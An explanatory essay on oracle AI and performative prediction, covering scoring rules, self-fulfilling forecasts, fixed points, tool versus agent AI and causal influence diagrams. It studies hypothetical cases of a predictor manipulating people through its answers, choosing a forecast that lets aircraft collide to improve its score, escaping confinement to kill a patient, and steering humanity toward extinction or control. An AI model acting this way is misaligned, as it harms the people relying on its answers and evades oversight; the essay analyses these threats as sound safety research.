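# Oracle AI and the Incentive to Make the World Easier to Predict

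## Question-answering AI and predictions that affect what they predict

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. People read its answers and decide what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

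Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, compares oracles with other types of advanced AI, including genies and sovereigns. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-term. If a town needed a bridge, an oracle would supply a design, a genie would build the bridge and stop, and a sovereign in charge of the region's transport would decide for itself whether to build one. Bostrom thinks there is little difference between genies and sovereigns, and that each type could more or less do the work of the others. An oracle that designs good bridges, for example, gets bridges built if people follow its designs. The types differ mainly in how much humans still decide. Narrow oracles with superhuman ability already exist,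 and Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator.

The safety case for oracles rests on a person reading each answer before anything happens and being able to ignore it. Bostrom argues that anyone who means to keep a genie under tight physical control might as well ask it only for blueprints, which amounts to using it as an oracle. He also thinks an oracle could be useful even if its goals did not match those of its users, but he sees a risk of misuse, since a working oracle will answer whoever controls it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke expect that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers. Whether an oracle needs motives at all is an old dispute. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues defend a version of the oracle proposal, the "Scientist AI", in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

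### How to score a probability

Many of the questions people would ask an oracle are about the future, such as whether a bank will fail or how likely a patient is to develop heart disease. An honest answer is usually a probability, and an oracle that answers with probabilities is a predictor. To train or test a predictor, its builders have to grade its probabilities against what happened. This is awkward because a 70% forecast of rain is neither right nor wrong when it rains.

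The most common solution is the Brier score, (*o* − *p*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *p* is the stated probability. Lower scores are better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic rule instead takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Full confidence in the right outcome earns zero, the best possible score, and full confidence in the wrong one earns minus infinity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this rule is the negative of the cross-entropy loss developers use to train large language models.

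Now suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and nothing the forecaster says can alter the weather. A forecaster who reports *r* pays (1 − *r*)² seven times in ten and *r*² the other three. The average is 0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*², which rearranges to 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)². The second term vanishes only at *r* = 0.7. Here are the averages for a few reports, with the logarithmic score turned into a penalty and measured in bits (logarithms to base 2):

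| Reported chance of rain | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

Shading the forecast in either direction worsens the expected score under both rules. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, when outcomes follow the distribution *q*, no report has a better expected score than *q* itself. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score, as with both rules here.

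Even the honest forecaster pays 0.21 or 0.88, though, and no skill will remove that cost, because it comes from the uncertainty of the weather. The 0.88 is the entropy of the outcome:

H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

Entropy measures how hard an outcome is to predict for somebody who knows its true probability. It is 1 bit for an event with a 50% chance, 0.47 bits at 90%, 0.08 bits at 99%, and zero for a certainty. It is symmetric, so an event with a 10% chance is as predictable as one with a 90% chance. The counterpart for the Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the event's true probability. It falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%.

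So the average logarithmic penalty is the sum of the outcome's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the added penalty for reporting the wrong probability. For the forecaster who says 90%, the 1.10 bits consist of 0.88 bits of entropy and 0.22 bits of divergence. Better forecasting reduces the divergence, but it leaves the entropy unchanged as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Scoring theory has relied on this condition from early on. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy explicitly assumed it in a 1956 paper.

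Developers now train language models on these scores. *AlphaBet* (2026) rewards forecasting agents mainly with the negative Brier score. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward in a live environment, where the agent's score depends on how real events turn out, and gives the worst possible reward, −1, to an agent that fails to state a valid probability. The choice of rule makes some difference in practice, even though reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score under every strictly proper rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five of these rules as rewards for one model, GPT-OSS-120b, with the questions and training budget held fixed. Training on the Brier score produced the best Brier score, while training on the logarithmic score produced the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities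 and observed frequencies. None of these formulas has a term for the forecast's effect on the event.

### Forecasts that move their target

People can respond to a prediction in ways that affect whether it comes true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) notes that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He contrasts this with the fictional Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 until a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank has failed, making the rumour true.

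In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) describes a bank run as a sequence in which the first depositor withdraws because he believes the bank is insolvent, and each withdrawal makes the next depositor more likely to believe it too. Biggs counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if the outcome would have been different had the depositors believed something else. A run on a bank that was insolvent all along doesn't meet this condition. He also requires that at least some of the people involved misread what happened and think their belief merely reflected the facts. The literature on forecasting uses a looser definition, in which a prediction is self-fulfilling if it is still right after somebody has announced it. This definition doesn't require anyone to misread what happened, or the prediction to have been false before it was announced.

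In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, a prediction that makes itself false, which he called the "suicidal prophecy". For example, when a traffic service reports that a route is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Ludwig von Mises gave a business example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that the boom will last until December, they will try to sell before then, which ends the boom early.

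Self-defeating predictions are often the useful ones. Koen Holtman observes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to defeat themselves. Suppose a predictor gives an epidemic an 80% chance, the health service responds by vaccinating everyone in time, and no epidemic comes. The warning was useful, but its Brier score is 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would have received. A useful prediction can therefore score poorly for accuracy even when the predictor's only goal is to forecast.

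A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts, in either direction. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that influenced the outcome, and so would invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). Correcting for the reaction does not obviously help, since the corrected forecast will cause a reaction of its own.

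### The response function and its fixed points

The reply came in 1954, in two papers. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody else hears them, from public ones. They then asked whether a public prediction could allow for its own effect and still come true.

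Let the response function *f*(*p*) be the probability of an event after a predictor announces the probability *p*. For the comet, *f* is constant because the announcement does not affect the probability. An announcement is self-fulfilling when *f*(*p*) = *p*, which means that *p* is a fixed point of *f*.

A made-up outbreak shows how this answers Morgenstern. Suppose the chance of the outbreak is 80% if people expect none, and that precautions lower it in proportion to the announced risk, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the forecaster announces 80%, the true probability drops to 32%. If the forecaster announces 32% instead, people relax and it rises to 61%. But if the forecaster announces 50%, the probability is 0.8 − 0.3, which is also 50%. Morgenstern's chase, in which the forecaster keeps replacing each announcement with the probability it produced, even leads to this answer here.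 The forecasts go 80, 32, 61, 44, 54, and close in on 50, because a ten-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by only six points. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if *f* always shrinks differences in this way, there is exactly one fixed point.

A fixed point exists under much weaker conditions, since the response function *f* only has to be continuous. Simon's argument, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, can be drawn in a square. The horizontal axis is the announced probability *p*, the vertical axis is the resulting probability *f*(*p*), and both run from 0 to 1. The two probabilities are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The graph of *f* starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and every point where it does is a fixed point. In symbols,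 *f*(*p*) − *p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1, so if *f* is continuous, the difference must be exactly zero for some *p* from 0 to 1. For forecasts over more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

Critics have challenged the condition that people's reactions change continuously with the forecast. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) for the view that this condition misdescribes social life and that the 1954 result rarely applies. Suppose a city closes a weak bridge whenever the announced chance of collapse is at least 50%. Any forecast below 50% leaves the bridge open, with a 90% chance of collapse, and any higher forecast closes it, which lowers the chance to 10%, so no forecast can be correct. Crowds tend to react more smoothly because people differ in how much warning they need before they act.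 The objection is therefore strongest where an oracle advises a single decision-maker with a fixed threshold.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, deals with the jump by letting the predictor randomise. If the predictor tosses a coin to choose between announcing 49% and 51% for each of many such bridges, its forecasts average 50% and half of the bridges collapse. Perdomo proves that a predictor can make average forecasts match average outcomes in this way however abruptly people respond, both overall and within chosen groups of cases. The match holds only on average, however, and each city's forecast, whether 49% or 51%, is still wrong by 41 points.

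Perdomo's result also fills a second gap in the 1954 papers, which proved that a correct public prediction exists but didn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would need to know every equation of the economy, including how far people will believe the forecast. Perdomo's method instead learns from observed pairs of forecasts and outcomes, with no model of how people respond. Existence is also less certain in richer economic models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

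When fixed points exist, their number depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits. Their response function slopes downwards, like the one for the outbreak, and if it is continuous it can cross the diagonal only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, so their response function slopes upwards and can cross the diagonal several times.

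Oesterheld and colleagues work out such a case. A newspaper's AI announces the probability *p* of a run on a certain bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The line starts slightly above the diagonal, at 8%, and crosses it at 10%. It then runs below the diagonal until 60%, above it until 90%, and below it again to the end. An announcement of 30% calms people a little, and the real probability falls to about 25%. An announcement of 80% alarms them, and the real probability rises to 82%. Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate. The 60% point is unstable, because if the newspaper publishes 61% and then keeps updating to whatever probability results, the figure drifts up towards 90%, while from 59% it drifts down towards 10%.

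Three different forecasts for the bank would therefore be correct on the same day, and whether it probably survives depends on which one the newspaper prints. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle about a startup's chances, knowing that investors will see the answer, where 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true once announced. Heitzig argues that whichever number the oracle reports, it makes a decision about the founder's world on grounds that the question didn't supply. Honesty doesn't determine which number the oracle reports, since all three are honest answers, but scoring the oracle on accuracy can, because some of the outcomes are easier to predict than others.

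## The argument that a predictor would simplify the world

Some AI safety researchers conclude that an oracle scored on accuracy might learn to push events towards the outcomes that are easiest to predict. For example, if a government asked it to forecast next winter's electricity demand, the oracle might push demand towards the level that is easiest to predict. An AI can also "simplify" in other ways that are easy to confuse with this one.

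- The predictor may use a simple model, such as a straight line through twenty years of figures. Demand stays as hard to predict as it was, and if the line fits badly, the forecasts get worse.
- It may give people a simplified answer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed this in 2012 as a problem of "distortion" and "simplification". An answer short enough for a minister to follow leaves things out, and the omissions can mislead.
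- It may report something it does not believe, for example a 90% chance of a shortage when its own estimate is 70%.
- It may change the demand. If its forecast of a shortage leads the government to ration electricity at a fixed level, next winter's demand becomes very easy to predict.

Only the last of these is simplifying the world. It often accompanies misreporting because, as Oesterheld and colleagues show, when a forecast can affect the outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes will happen. But each can occur alone. A forecaster can lie about a comet without affecting its path. The newspaper that can accurately announce either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run doesn't misreport in either case, but its choice may still decide whether the bank survives.

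*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of expert forecasting. If a financial institution has misreported an economic figure, for instance, investigators can subpoena its documents. Those documents could expose a false report, but they would show no discrepancy in an accurate forecast that somebody had picked for its effect.

### The argument in four premises

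1. Developers score the predictor on whether its answers come true.
2. Its answers affect events.
3. Some of the outcomes it can bring about are easier to predict than others.
4. Training, or the predictor's own reasoning, selects answers for that effect.

If all four hold, the predictor's answers will tend to make the world more predictable, even if nobody intended this and the predictor has no goal beyond its score. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) describes a version of this in a forecasting system whose makers wanted only accuracy. Rubi and Johannes argue for it directly in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), and add that attempts to make the world predictable could be very dangerous even if they never lead to a self-fulfilling forecast.

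### Do developers score answers on what happens next?

Most predictors learn from the past, and a forecast made today can't change whether a bank failed in 2008. Training on settled events therefore never rewards a predictor for influencing outcomes. Rubi and Johannes, who worry about oracles, accept that historical training data contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast affected the outcome.

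This is a good objection to careless versions of the argument, but it applies to fewer systems than it used to. FutureWorld already rewards forecasting agents according to how real events turn out. Developers can also introduce this kind of feedback unintentionally when they choose which model to keep. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a defence of oracles, warns that choosing between saved versions of a model based on their errors after deployment would create pressure to steer the world. A company does roughly this if it runs ten forecasting models for a year and keeps the one with the best record.

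In Chan's model, where the expert's report can affect the event, strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter the expert from manipulating the world. Chan also constructs a simple class of scoring rules that does deter manipulation in that model, so the problem comes from the usual choice of rule and need not arise with every rule.

### How much can an answer change?

Hardly anyone disputes that forecasts sometimes affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) describes a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the odder example of prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic or research partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, which may influence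 whether potential partners get in touch.

The serious doubt is about how much a predictor could influence the world. Most forecasts compete with many others, and a probability carries little information. A predictor that answers in whole percentages has 101 possible answers, so each answer carries less than seven bits. That may be enough to set off a bank run, but it is not enough to teach somebody to build a weapon. A blueprint carries far more information, and it could include a function that the people who build from it fail to notice. An oracle's influence therefore depends a great deal on what its users ask for.

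Still, even a single number has more influence as people come to trust the oracle, and they trust a good oracle because its answers are right. Its users could remove the influence by never reading its answers, but then they would have no use for it. The influence can also be indirect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a model whose forecasts take into account that other AIs will predict its outputs and act on those predictions. In that case, the forecast and the world depend on each other even before anybody reads the forecast.

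### Are some outcomes easier to predict?

A forecast might affect events without making them more or less predictable. Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle whose forecasts move the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so prices move in the predicted direction. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecast of either an 85% or a 15% chance of a rise would prove accurate if announced. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.13, so the predictor gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

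However, a small difference in predictability is enough to break an exact tie like this. If the pessimistic forecast that comes true is 30% instead of 15%, its expected score worsens to 0.21, and the optimistic forecast wins. It wins because it leads to the more predictable outcome, regardless of whether a rise is good for anyone. If the two accurate forecasts were 70% and 15%, the same predictor would do better by forecasting 15%, which makes a rise less likely. But a small difference in predictability gives only a small incentive, and other pressures in training might easily outweigh it.

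*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the best case for such a predictor as a fixed point that is both stable and likely, so that many causes lead to the predicted result. It adds that the predictor will often do better still with an answer that is close to a fixed point but shifts the world towards easier predictions. The mathematical proof of why the usual scores can favour such answers comes later.

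Self-defeating forecasts complicate this argument. Suppose two aircraft have a 90% chance of colliding if one pilot holds her course and a 1% chance if she turns. She turns if the predictor announces a risk of at least 20%. The best-scoring announcement in whole percentages is then 20%, the lowest that makes her turn, with an expected Brier score of 0.05 (lower is better). Announcing 90% would also make her turn, but it would score 0.80 because the collision would almost never happen.

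Now suppose she is more stubborn and turns only if the announced probability is 80% or higher. Announcing 80% saves the aircraft but brings a penalty of 0.63. Announcing 79% leaves her on course, so the aircraft probably collide, but the penalty is only 0.10. A predictor that accounted for its own influence and optimized only its score would announce 79%.

The safe flight is the more predictable outcome for both pilots, since a turn leaves only a 1% chance of collision. But the predictor cannot announce 1%, because then neither pilot would turn. The incentive therefore depends on how well an answer scores on the outcome it brings about, not just on which reachable outcome has the lowest entropy. With this correction, the third premise is hard to deny in general, but the incentive can favour safety or disaster, depending on how people react.

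### Does anything select answers for their effects?

The first three premises establish only that a predictor could get a better score by using its influence. For this to happen, either training has to reward the predictor for that better score, or the predictor has to search for it through its own reasoning.

Many critics reject the argument at this point. A predictor works out what will happen, while a planner also ranks the possible futures and looks for an output that leads to a highly ranked one. A predictor can foresee the effects of its own answer without ranking them, just as a chess commentator can see that a move loses without playing for either side. Bengio and colleagues base their design on this distinction and propose consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of deployed answers are never used to reward, rank or select the predictor. They compare a harmful outcome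 that is hard to bring about to a needle in a haystack. To find it reliably, a system needs some signal that it is getting closer, and their training would not provide one.

One reply is that a predictor can arrive at a self-fulfilling answer without any such signal. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor that doesn't identify itself as the predictor. Its model of the world just includes something whose forecasts always seem to come true. To predict the future, it predicts what that thing will forecast and how people will respond, then revises both until it reaches a fixed point, where the forecast and the response are consistent.

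But this process stops at whichever consistent answer it reaches, whether or not that makes the outcome predictable. For the outbreak described earlier, where precautions reduce the risk in proportion to the forecast, repeated revision leads to 50%, the probability at which the outcome is least predictable. So a predictor that lacks self-awareness may still accidentally determine whether there is a boom or a crash, which could be harmful, but it needn't make the world simpler.

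Rubi and Johannes have a reply that bears more directly on simplifying the world. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its answer when choosing the answer, and consequence-aware otherwise. The two behave identically on past events, because their answers can't affect those events. Developers therefore can't tell from low training error which kind they have, and the difference appears only after deployment. Rubi and Johannes think complete blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to make it more likely.

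Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that dangerous predictors are rare among all the predictors with any given level of error, so training is unlikely to produce one unless something steers it there. This argument holds only if training picks among predictors without much bias, which they list as an assumption of their safety result. A later section covers experiments that test which side is right for particular training methods. Leaving that evidence aside, the fourth premise is plausible where developers reward or select predictors by live results, but much weaker where they train once on a fixed dataset.

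An example from an early internet discussion of oracles depends almost entirely on the premise that a predictor would simplify the world. Someone gives an AI data about a person and asks about the person's medical condition. The AI can answer with 90% reliability. It could answer with 100% reliability if the person were dead, so it escapes its confinement and kills them.

The example makes two large assumptions. First, the question must be about the person's condition at some later time. If it is about their condition at the moment of asking, killing them doesn't make the answer any more correct. Second, the AI must search over everything it could do in the world, even though it was only asked to choose an answer. If both assumptions hold, the AI does gain by killing the person, because an honest 90% forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09 and a correct forecast made with certainty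 has none. An AI that only searches over possible answers would have to use its answer to persuade someone else to kill the person, and most medical questions give it little opportunity to do that.

### Would the most predictable world have people in it?

Rubi and Johannes take the argument to its conclusion. They observe that life is fairly chaotic, so in the most predictable worlds all humans may be dead or controlled by a malign superintelligence. This claim depends on more than the four premises.

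The argument depends on three conditions. First, the questions must be about people. Human extinction would make elections and share prices very easy to forecast, but it would do little to make earthquakes easier to forecast. Second, the predictor must have enough power to cause the extinction, either through answers that people act on or by some other means. Third, it must be able to foresee the result better than it could foresee ordinary life. The period of collapse would probably be among the hardest stretches of history to forecast, so forecasting would become easier only after the collapse was over.

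That makes the time horizon crucial. A myopic predictor, one concerned only with the score of its present answer, can gain only by removing the uncertainty in that one question. It would benefit from a catastrophe only if the catastrophe was over before the question resolved, and a much milder push would usually achieve most of the same gain. Moving an event from 99% to certainty improves the expected Brier score by about 0.01. But a predictor that adds up its scores over a million such questions could gain about 10,000, as much as it would by avoiding 10,000 fully confident wrong answers. Rubi and Johannes therefore think that myopia is quite likely necessary for a safe oracle, and possibly close to sufficient.

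With a long horizon, it also matters whether a perfect answer scores 0 or 1. The Brier score gives a perfect answer a penalty of 0, while Oesterheld and colleagues use a version in which it earns 1. Both versions recommend the same report for any single question, but they create different incentives for a predictor that maximises its lifetime total. If answers can only be penalised, a world where nobody asks any more questions is as good as a world of perfect forecasts. If a perfect answer earns 1, the predictor misses out on points when people die, because they stop asking questions. The best world for that predictor would be full of people who keep asking easy questions.

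This second possibility is not very comforting, since a tightly controlled population would be easy to predict. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* illustrates a nudge towards predictability by quoting Demski's story, in which the narrator keeps thinking of Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever.

In an older argument, an oracle causes extinction by seeking computing power rather than by simplifying the world. According to LessWrong's wiki, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that every oracle has a goal, because it must somehow select the few correct beliefs from the many incorrect ones. More computing power would help with this, so the oracle might turn all the matter outside its box into computers and kill everything alive. The argument assumes that a system that searches over beliefs will also search over actions, but a system could do the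 first without the second. The simplification argument also depends on a search over actions, and both arguments require a system powerful enough to carry out its plan.

The modest version of the claim assumes much less. A trusted predictor could make markets a little calmer or people a little more conventional through its ordinary answers alone, if something selects those answers for their effects.

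### The dark room

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued over a similar puzzle about animals. The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a creature's model of the world assigned to what the creature then sensed. The logarithmic penalty for forecasts uses the same formula. Critics ask why, then, animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

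Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), which they wrote as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that a creature minimises H(*s* | *m*), the average surprise of its sensory signals *s* given its model *m*. The critics mistakenly consider H(*s*), the entropy of the signals alone, which a dark room does minimise. The model includes expectations that evolution built in, so an animal that expects a rich environment will find the dark room surprising and leave. Friston adds that animals that live in caves have models that suit caves.

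A small calculation illustrates the reply. Suppose a creature's model always assigns a 90% chance to light and a 10% chance to darkness, and nothing can alter the model. The creature's average surprise is 0.47 bits in a meadow that is light 90% of the time, and 3.3 bits in a room that is always dark, even though the room is perfectly predictable. All of the surprise in the room is divergence, the extra surprise that comes from expecting the wrong thing, and the creature can avoid it only by going outside.

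A predictor in the same position would soon learn to expect darkness with near certainty, and its penalty would fall almost to zero. The animal's built-in expectations protect it because evidence can't revise them, but developers train a predictor to revise its expectations in response to evidence. So even if Friston's reply is right about animals, it gives no reason to think that an oracle would avoid the dark room.

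It may not be right about animals either. Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger would not give the creature a reason to leave a dark room, because the hunger and the death that follows are both highly predictable. They also suspect that the appeal to built-in expectations is trivial. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, the theory can explain any behaviour by adding another prediction.

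Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark try to make the reply more substantial in *Controlled Optimism*. They suggest that creatures have optimistic expectations, such as expecting adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and look for food to make these expectations true. Sun and Firestone respond in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that an expectation is optimistic only in relation to something the creature wants, so the explanation still relies on desires. They also observe that people who foresee a stock-market crash do not generally try to cause one. Human forecasters can expect an outcome without pursuing it, but the worry about oracles, as in the fourth premise, is that accuracy itself could come to function as a desire.

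Another reply, made by Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) in *Curious Inferences*, is that a creature which minimises its errors over the long run will be curious, since exploring now improves its later predictions. Sun and Firestone ask whether the long run means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. A long horizon gives an oracle a reason to learn about the world, but it could make matters worse, because it also gives the oracle a reason to accept years of disorder in exchange for a predictable world afterwards.

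Designers could try to copy the animals by giving an oracle fixed expectations of a lively, populated world. Its forecasts would then be wrong whenever the world grew duller, and if it could influence events, it would have a reason to push them back towards what it expected. But those expectations would work as goals, and somebody would have to decide which features of the present world to include. Rubi and Johannes raise the same difficulty about an oracle that picks the better of two self-fulfilling stock forecasts. Its builders would have to tell it what is good for humanity, a problem they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

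## How a predictor differs from an agent

The fourth premise is that training, or the predictor's own reasoning, selects answers for their effects. Researchers usually call a system that selects its outputs this way an agent. So whether an oracle would simplify the world depends partly on whether an AI can answer hard questions without being an agent.

### The tool AI dispute

Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that an AI can't answer questions without a goal, at least not in the way people imagine. It must search for the few good answers among the many bad ones, and that search needs a goal, which also guides what information the AI gathers and which methods it tries. People overlook the goal because they overlook it in themselves. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't feel that they are pursuing anything, but the answer depends on a watch they chose to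 buy and a brain that evolution shaped to find things out.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the opposite view in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky worked. The relevant part is on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky's model for advanced AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it or ask for another. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. In his description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives.

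*Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. On Karnofsky's account, an agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would show both plans to a person.

Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from the oracles the institute discussed, which he took to be agents either locked in a box or carefully designed to "wish" to be helpful. But if an oracle is any AI that only outputs answers, a tool AI is one kind of oracle. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a program wants anything. He found Yudkowsky's 2008 argument too vague to show otherwise, since ordinary software searches all the time without scheming.

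Yudkowsky's reply in 2012 was stronger because it dealt with the second step. Displaying a result is easy when the result is a route, but the full reason for a chess program's move is a tree of billions of positions, which nobody could read. A tool would have to choose a summary, and if it chose the one it predicted would leave the user with the right beliefs, it would be selecting its output for its effect on a person. In a harmful example from the same discussion, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI reports that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide. The forecast is accurate, and the outcome meets the patient's request because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

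Much of this dispute comes from using "search" for two different things. Google Maps searches over routes a driver could take, but it doesn't search over possible screen displays for one that would make the driver behave in a certain way. Yudkowsky argued convincingly in 2008 that some search is needed, whether over hypotheses, methods or routes. But the fourth premise requires the oracle to search over its own possible answers and rank them by what each would cause.

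Defenders of oracles have often made a similar point by distinguishing predictors from planners. A planner combines a predictor with a loop that scores each possible output by its consequences, and they argue that a predictor won't have this loop unless somebody adds it. This is true of programs that people write by hand, but developers train modern predictors, and training might produce such a loop without anybody intending it.

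### Why people turn tools into agents

Even if pure tool AIs are possible, people may turn them into agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) gives an economic argument for this and an argument about intelligence.

The economic argument is that requiring a person to approve every step slows everything down. If human review takes half the time of each trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of trading. Branwen also describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, decided more and more games.

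The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can also choose to only communicate, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

The economic argument has held up well. *AlphaBet* and *FutureWorld*, for instance, both train forecasting agents. The argument about intelligence, though, relies on a very loose sense of "agent". A program can choose which part of a photograph to examine closely without affecting anything outside the computer, but if it commissions a survey, the survey itself might change people's opinions. Karnofsky's answer for that case was that a tool could recommend collecting more data and leave the decision to its users.

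Branwen also points out that Google Maps is less passive than it looks. So many drivers follow its directions that it changes the traffic, and people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly complain that navigation apps make congestion worse. Although this shows that a tool can have a large influence, it doesn't show that the program picks routes because of that influence. Settling that question requires a test that can tell whether the program chooses routes for their effect on traffic or merely affects traffic by recommending them.

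### Causal influence diagrams

One such test uses a causal influence diagram, which is a drawing of a decision problem with three kinds of node:

- A decision node stands for something the system chooses.
- A reward node, which the technical literature calls a utility node, stands for what the system maximises.
- Chance nodes stand for everything else.

An arrow means that one thing influences another. An arrow into a decision node means that the system has that information when it decides.

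*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces its method with a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the reward. Physical activity is a chance node with an arrow to fitness, but the program can't observe it directly. The program receives only a step count from a fitness tracker, so arrows run from activity to the step count and from the step count to the recommendation.

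They then draw the diagram for an oracle that somebody asks about the price of a stock in a week's time. The answer is the decision, and the oracle earns a reward if the answer turns out to be correct. Correctness depends on the question, the answer and the state of the world, which here means the price, so each of these has an arrow to the reward. People who read the answer will trade on it, so there is also an arrow from the answer to the price. That leaves two paths from the answer to the reward:

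answer → reward

answer → stock price → reward

Any predictor scored on how well it forecasts a price has an incentive to forecast accurately. If its forecast can also affect the price, it has an incentive to push the price toward the forecast, for example by predicting a bankruptcy that the prediction itself helps cause.

In general, a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a path runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. The 2019 paper required only a path from the thing to the reward. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. They therefore also required the path to start at the decision. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) call the kind of incentive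 identified by this stricter rule an instrumental control incentive.

If the diagram is right and contains no path, there is no incentive. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and whether one exists depends on the numbers. The stock diagram is the same whether the oracle's answer halves the price or moves it by a thousandth of a cent, but a movement that small doesn't affect whether the answer counts as correct, so the oracle gains nothing from it.

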